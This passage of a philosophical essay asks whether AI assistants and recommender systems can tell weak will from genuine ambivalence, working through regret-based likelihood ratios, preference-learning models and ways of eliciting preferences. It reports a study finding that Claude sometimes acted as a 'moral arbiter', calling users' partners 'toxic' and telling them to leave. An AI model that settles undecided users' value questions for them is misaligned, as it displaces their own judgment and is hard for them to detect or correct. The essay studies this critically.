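Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that we can understand the method through structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, without assuming an inner rational agent. This may answer the psychological objection. But there may be more than one way to make an undecided person's attitudes fit together, and then the requirement doesn't determine which one to choose.

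Thoma (2026) develops this problem in *The precision fallacy*. She grants, for the sake of argument, that rational people have complete and consistent preferences. Her example is a choice between two equally priced flats, one small with a short commute and the other large and close to nature. Someone might choose the first after an annoying journey and the second after looking at pictures of a forest. Even if this person ought to settle on a preference, their present desires may not determine which one. Until they settle it, Thoma argues, there may be no fact about which flat serves their interests better, as far as these depend on their own attitudes. She adds that it is sometimes right to call such shifting choices weakness of will, "but clearly not always".

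This supports the argument about Tomas without assuming that indecision is harmless. Perhaps he ought to make up his mind, but he still hasn't, and the assistant couldn't do it for him by choosing an answer and calling it his.

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "as judged by themselves". One reading covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism. The other gives real content to the claim that people want the choices a nudge steers them towards, but applies to far fewer cases.

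Sunstein (2017) replies by distinguishing three kinds of case. In the first, people have clear preferences beforehand and a nudge helps them act on those preferences. In the second, which he regards as a special case of the first, people have a self-control problem. In the third, people would be content with more than one outcome, or the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. He says the third kind creates "special challenges" and may require us to investigate people's welfare directly or look at what informed, active choosers typically select.

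Nadia clearly has the self-control problem. Tomas is closest to the remaining cases, though being torn isn't the same as being content with either result. Sunstein's suggestions might help an assistant that has to choose one default for everyone. But if most well-informed people with an early alarm go to bed, that only shows what they prefer. Tomas may care more than they do about having an hour to himself, so an assistant that follows the majority might be acting sensibly, but it wouldn't be siding with him.

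There may also be fewer people like Nadia than designers suppose. In a post about his paper, Sugden (2016) doubts that the self-control problems people admit to are the main cause of unhealthy choices. Someone who ignores expert advice may think it doesn't suit her circumstances, and Sugden expects people to prefer such explanations to admitting error. He may underestimate how readily people criticise themselves for staying up late. But a designer who assumes that anyone watching at midnight privately wants to stop will wrongly treat many ambivalent and contented viewers as akratic.

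### Assistants that supply the verdict

In the cases so far, the assistant has opposed a request. It can also supply a verdict because the user asks for one, as in "Tell me whether I should leave him." That request doesn't conflict with any verdict of the user's, so premise 1 doesn't apply. But if she is undecided, the answer still comes from a source other than her own verdict.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several risks, including whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user handed over moral and value judgments, and whether the user handed over actions that express their values. On a test set, over 95%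 of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases of each risk occurred in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases of at least one risk occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. The 8% covers all three risks and measures the potential for harm rather than actual harm, so it isn't the share of users whom the assistant told how to live.

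Sharma and colleagues found that the assistant acted as a "moral arbiter" in some groups of conversations involving value judgments. In romantic matters, it labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users they must leave, without directing them back to their own values. Users almost always asked for these judgments and rarely disputed them.

The study doesn't show how many of these users were ambivalent. Someone who asks "Am I wrong?" may have reached a verdict and want reassurance, or may be akratic and hope for an excuse. If she is undecided and adopts the assistant's answer, premise 4 describes what has happened, even if the advice is good. The same may be true when she takes a friend's advice, and people don't always object to that. But either of them would be wrong to tell her that she had known the answer all along.

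It would also be hard to detect afterwards. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, such as users expressing regret within the same conversation. Some users had sent messages the assistant drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed cases for value judgments, but they warn that people may regret a judgment without telling the assistant, or never notice the influence. Such harm may be especially hard to detect in ambivalent people. An akratic user who follows bad advice can compare it with what she thought all along, but someone who had no verdict may come to regard the assistant's as her own.

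User ratings don't solve the problem either. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of positive ratings than average. People may rate a conversation well because they like getting a definite answer or are grateful for good advice, even if the answer wasn't already theirs.

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should treat users' choices, and they often use these documents to produce training data. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's choices, including ones it wouldn't make itself, and to consider whether users would, on reflection, endorse relying on it.

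That test is easier to apply to Nadia, who has already reflected and concluded that she should sleep, though the assistant would still need to know whether she wanted help doing so. Tomas may never work out by reflection whether to sleep or watch. But he might be quite sure, on reflection, that he doesn't want an assistant to settle the question for him. An assistant that deferred to him would play the episode when he asked for it, without telling him that watching was what he really wanted.

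## Telling the two conflicts apart from what people say and do

An assistant can treat Nadia and Tomas differently only if it can tell which kind of conflict each has. Suppose it has a record of their last ten evenings, and each watched another episode on six nights and went to bed on four.

One explanation of such a record is that the person always judges it best to sleep but gives in to temptation on 60% of nights. Another is that the person has no verdict and happens to be drawn more strongly to the series on 60% of nights. Both explanations give any particular sequence of six late nights and four early ones the same probability, 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴, so the record doesn't favour either. A hundred more nights at the same rate wouldn't help, because both explanations would still give them the same probability.

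Other choices, such as trying to avoid temptation, may reveal more. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommendation algorithms, cites an experiment in which the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set screen-time limits on their phones that they couldn't easily override. The economists took the results as clear evidence of self-control problems. But setting a limit shows that someone has made a decision, not that he has a verdict. Tomas might set the same limit in March to protect the plan he chose by tossing a coin.

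### Adding the morning after

Suppose the assistant also asks each morning whether the user regrets the evening before. An akratic user should mostly regret the nights she watched, since on those nights she did what she judged to be worse. After an early night she has little to regret. An ambivalent user gives up something he cares about whatever he does, so his regrets should fall on both kinds of night. The following probabilities are invented to illustrate this:

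| | Akratic | Ambivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after watching | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Regret after stopping | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Now suppose a user reports regret after five of the six nights of watching and after none of the four early nights. If each morning's answer is independent of the others, the probability of these answers is:

- **If akratic:** 0.8⁵ × 0.2 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.043
- **If ambivalent:** 0.4⁵ × 0.6 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.0008

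The answers are about 54 times as probable if the user is akratic as if the user is ambivalent. Without the answers about early nights, the ratio would be only about 11 to 1, because an ambivalent person may also regret staying up. The assistant therefore has to ask about both early and late nights.

Another user might also report five regrets, but three after watching and two after stopping. On the same assumptions, his answers favour ambivalence by 24 to 1. The two users have identical viewing records and the same number of regrets, and differ only in which evenings they regret.

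A ratio of 54 to 1 makes the probability that the first user is akratic 54 in 55 only if the two conditions seemed equally likely beforehand. If ambivalent viewers were ten times as common as akratic ones, the odds after ten mornings would be 5.4 to 1.

### What the regret is about

Asking what the person regrets can help too. John, the would-be priest, regrets that he had to choose at all. Swindell distinguishes this from regretting how one ranked one's desires. Tomas hasn't decided anything, but he can have a regret like John's. He may say that he wishes the day had more hours, both after a late night and after an early one.

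Nadia regrets her own choice because she ranked sleep first, and still does, but didn't act on that ranking. "I knew I should have stopped" expresses her regret, and "I wish I didn't have to choose" expresses Tomas's.

Swindell adds that a person can regret the harm his choice did to someone else without regretting the choice. Agamemnon may regret the wrong he did to Iphigenia even if he stands by saving his army. Similarly, Tomas may be sorry in the morning that the television kept his flatmate awake. He would then mainly regret the late nights, as Nadia does, even though he still hasn't settled how he should spend his evenings.

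Guilt could have the same effect. Suppose Tomas grew up in a family that disapproved of television, and he feels bad after watching whether or not he thinks he chose wrongly. If he reports regret with probability 0.7 after watching and 0.2 after stopping, the answers that favoured akrasia by 54 to 1 now favour it by only about 2 to 1. He may also want to please the assistant. If it has reminded him about sleep all week, he can easily guess the expected answer.

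Rationalising has the opposite effect. If Nadia tells herself on three of her five regretful mornings that the episode was worth it after all, she reports only two regrets. The calculation then favours ambivalence by 4 to 1, although her evenings haven't changed.

Judgment shift can mislead the assistant too. If temptation changed Nadia's judgment at eleven and the change had worn off by breakfast, she would regret her late nights just as an akratic person does. The calculation compares only two explanations, so it can't detect this third one. To find out what Nadia judged best at eleven, the assistant would have to ask her then, and the question might interrupt the temptation.

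### How psychologists measure ambivalence

Psychologists have measured ambivalence for decades, usually in the wide sense of having opposed attitudes towards the same thing. One common method is to ask people how positive the good side of something is, ignoring the bad side, and then how negative the bad side is, ignoring the good. The Griffin index combines the positive rating *P* and the negative rating *N*:

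ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part is higher when the two reactions are strong, and the second lowers the score when one is stronger than the other. Suppose Nadia rates a late episode 3 out of 4 for its good side and 4 for its bad side. Her score is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. Someone who sees little good in late episodes and a great deal of harm might rate them 1 and 4, for a score of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Someone with weak reactions of 1 and 1 would score 1.

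Tomas could give the same ratings as Nadia and also score 2.5. Both see a lot to be said on each side, and the index measures this correctly. But Nadia has also reached a conclusion, and the ratings don't measure that. The difference between 4 and 3 doesn't show that Tomas has reached one, because he rated each side while ignoring the other and may not have compared them at all. Someone who had concluded that watching and sleeping were equally good might answer 4 and 4 and get the highest possible score, even though she had settled the question.

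Researchers also ask people how torn, mixed or conflicted they feel. Nadia may feel this as strongly as Tomas, so the answers may not tell the two conflicts apart. Asking about indecision distinguishes them better, but Nadia might say she feels indecisive when she means that she can't bring herself to turn off the screen.

Neither measure was meant to detect a missing verdict, so failing to detect one isn't a fault in either. To detect one, a researcher could ask whether, all things considered, the person thinks one option is better, thinks they are equally good, or hasn't settled the question. The answer could still be mistaken or insincere, but it would be about the verdict itself.

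### Inferring what people value from what they do

Computer scientists face a related problem when they write programs that infer people's preferences from their choices. The simplest programs assume that people usually choose what they value most and that exceptions are random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, pointed out that such a program would misjudge the preferences of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

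Their own program is given the route an imaginary person takes through a small town to lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop she passes on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The program models many possible people, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, what they believe about it and how steeply they discount later rewards. It then calculates which of them would be most likely to take the given route. It can explain the routes by inferring that Alice preferred the café but gave in when she was close to the donuts, and that Beth avoided the shop because she expected to give in too.

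In one test, the person ate at a donut shop on two trips out of three. The program still gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same trips agreed. A program that didn't allow for temptation concluded that she preferred donuts. The first program makes progress on cases like Nadia's because it doesn't equate what a person does most often with what she values most.

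The human judges also relied on background information. The 120 people who had seen the walker choose the café on earlier trips rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of her route. Other participants, who knew nothing about her earlier choices, more often suggested that she had a false belief or liked one donut shop better than the other.

But the program can't represent Tomas. Every person it models assigns a definite value to each restaurant, so each ranks the restaurants or is indifferent between them. The 0.59 figure describes uncertainty about a ranking the program assumes the person has. If Tomas were the one walking to lunch, the program's output might be just as uncertain, but only about which ranking he had, not about whether he had one.

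Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the difficulty goes deeper than choosing a better model of temptation. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into behaviour. A program sees only the behaviour, *p(R)*. For any reward function whatever, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour it has seen. Nadia's ten nights fit each of these descriptions:

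- She wanted to watch on the six nights she watched and to sleep on the other four, and she acted perfectly rationally.
- She wanted the reverse every night and always did the opposite of what would satisfy her.
- She wanted nothing, and this is simply how she behaves.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a program can't dismiss these descriptions as contrived just by preferring simple explanations. All three are about as short as any description that fits the behaviour, and shorter than a realistic account of Nadia's wants and weaknesses, which would have to specify exactly when and how strongly temptation affects her. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the realistic account gives another of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything we thought she did.

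Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the program needs what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't derive these from behaviour. The probabilities of regret in the table are assumptions of this kind. Saying "I regret it" is also behaviour, and it counts as evidence of akrasia only if people who say it usually mean it. This isn't a reason to give up on the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree when they judge one another's wants and lapses, so they must share some assumptions. But anyone who uses morning reports should state their assumptions and check how much depends on them, as in the example of Tomas's guilt.

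Even in this very general framework, every description includes a reward function. The last description, in which all outcomes have a reward of zero, comes closest to having no verdict. But it describes someone who doesn't care what happens, whereas Tomas cares about both options.

### Two selves, one of them in charge of the truth

Companies that recommend videos face this problem in practice. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl while the guest hopes he will take it away.

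In their model, each user has an impulsive system 1 and a thoughtful system 2. After each video, system 1 keeps the user watching with probability *p*. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. After each video, system 2 still wants more with probability *q*. On average, the user wants to watch 1/(1 − *q*) videos but watches 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*). If *q* is 2/3 and *p* is 3/4, the user wants to watch three videos and watches six.

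A company sees only the six, so it needs other evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to spend and comparing the answer with how long they actually spend, to measure "regretful use". They also suggest adding breaks. If many users leave as soon as there is a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there.

This describes Nadia well. Applying the model to Tomas requires deciding which of his wishes belongs to system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat system 2's as the "actual" ones. That is reasonable when the other set consists of impulses. But Tomas's wish to watch isn't an impulse he would disown on reflection, so both of his conflicting wishes would have to belong to system 2. If he left during a break, the company might conclude that it had freed him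 from a temptation, when the break had only led him to choose one thing he wanted over another.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) makes a similar stipulation. It models users who choose according to a weighted mixture of an item's "enrichment" and "temptation", and it defines enrichment as what they genuinely want. The model can therefore represent a user who acts against her true preference, but not one who has no true preference.

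### Letting people answer "neither"

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone whose choices gradually improve. A standard assumption is that the learner has "no regret", in the technical sense that her average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero. From that assumption alone, the observer can in general learn only which action she most prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the rest. But this learner's reward function is fixed from the start, and she is getting better at satisfying it. She is more like Tomas's neighbour, who doesn't yet know whether he has an early shift, than like Tomas.

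Letting Tomas say that he can't rank his options would represent him more directly. Developers often train AI systems on people's comparisons of two answers, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that these comparisons generally force people to pick one. Forcing a choice can also make a rational person look irrational. If Tomas has to pick, he may say "sleep" on Monday and "watch" on Tuesday, and a program will record an inconsistency or a lapse. The paper concludes that current methods are flawed from the start. That seems too sweeping, since people can easily rank many pairs of answers, but the criticism is fair for the pairs they can't rank.

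In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers when a person compares two options: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They note that programs usually discard comparisons people couldn't make, but argue that these comparisons are informative because they show where a person's objectives conflict.

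Their model gives each option a separate value for each objective. Suppose there are two objectives, free time and rest, and watching is 2 points better than sleeping for free time and 6 points worse for rest. The model computes a score for each answer, and the higher the score, the more probable the answer:

- "Watching is better" scores half the sum of the differences, (2 − 6)/2 = −2.
- "Sleeping is better" scores the same with the sign reversed, 2.
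- "Equivalent" scores a constant, here 0.5.
- "Incomparable" scores 5.7γ, where 5.7 measures how far apart the two differences are and γ is how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives. (A further constant is set to zero here.)

The probability of each answer is proportional to *e* raised to its score. With the invented numbers used here, if γ is 1, the person answers "incomparable" with a probability of about 97%. If γ is 0.1, the most probable answer is that sleeping is better, at about 68%. Unlike any of the earlier models, this one can represent two people who see exactly the same advantages in each option, only one of whom reaches a verdict.

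People may still answer "incomparable" for different reasons. Drago and colleagues distinguish people who see a real conflict from people who can't answer because they lack information or the question is unclear. Their model covers only those who see a real conflict. A program that received this answer from Tomas's neighbour would have to ask another question to learn that he was just waiting to hear about his shift.

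The model also predicts only how people compare options, not what they do afterwards. Nadia may answer that sleeping is better and press play a minute later. Kleinberg and colleagues' model can represent this gap between verdict and action, but it can't represent a person who has no verdict, as Drago and colleagues' model can. A program that had to tell Nadia from Tomas would need to represent both the gap and the missing verdict.

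### When asking produces the answer

*Recommended Selves* argues that what people do online is a poor guide to which of their desires they want to have. Someone may watch a video because she hates it and never want to see another like it. A system that records only her viewing can't detect this, so the natural remedy is to ask her.

Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a system that does this while people browse short videos on YouTube. Users name a kind of video and mark it "See More" or "Avoid", and the system prompts them about uncertain cases as they come up. It also suggests new preferences. For example, it may suggest avoiding video game clips if a user watches several and then dislikes one.

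Barua and colleagues don't assume that users arrive with a finished list of preferences, because they recognise that people may not have worked out their competing goals. But a user who is ambivalent about game clips has no way to say so. She can label them "See More" or "Avoid", or she can leave them off her list, which makes her look like someone who has no view about them. A single video can match both a "See More" preference and an "Avoid" preference, but this shows only that her preferences conflict, not whether she has settled the conflict.

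Barua and colleagues compared eight people who used Compass for ten days with seven who had to start any changes themselves. Compass users revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. About 49% of the videos Compass users watched matched something they had said they wanted more of, compared with 20% in the other group. But the match was measured against each person's preferences at the end of a session, some of which Compass had suggested or helped to refine. The better match could mean that Compass identified what people already wanted, or that people came to want what it suggested.

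Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research suggesting that the second possibility is common. People often form their preferences when asked, and the result depends on the question. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the figures are equivalent. Their preferences may also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, people tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer itself influences how their preferences form.

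They propose treating preferences as layered and changing, made up of short-term wants, practical goals, commitments and values that may conflict. This allows for conflict and for the assistant's influence, but the layers can conflict in both Nadia and Tomas. To tell their cases apart, we would still need to know whether each had reached a verdict about what to do.

Tomas is more open to this influence than Nadia because he has no verdict to compare a suggestion with. If the assistant asks every morning whether he regrets staying up, he may start to look for regrets, and if it asks whether he missed anything by going to bed, he may find things he missed. Asking only the first question could make an ambivalent record look akratic.

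Varying the wording of a question can serve as a check. The assistant could sometimes ask whether the episode was worth the lost sleep, and sometimes whether an early night would have been worth missing the episode. If Tomas says yes to both on similar mornings, his answers depend on the wording, and he probably has no settled verdict. Nadia's answers should change less. The check isn't decisive, because Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and some of those people may have had a verdict.

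A question may also lead Tomas to make up his mind. If he thinks it over, concludes that sleep is better and still thinks so a week later without being prompted, he has a verdict of his own, even though the assistant's question started him thinking. His verdict now doesn't show that he had one all along, so the assistant shouldn't reinterpret his earlier late nights as akrasia. If he says he doesn't know, the assistant should record that answer and not keep asking until he gives a different one.
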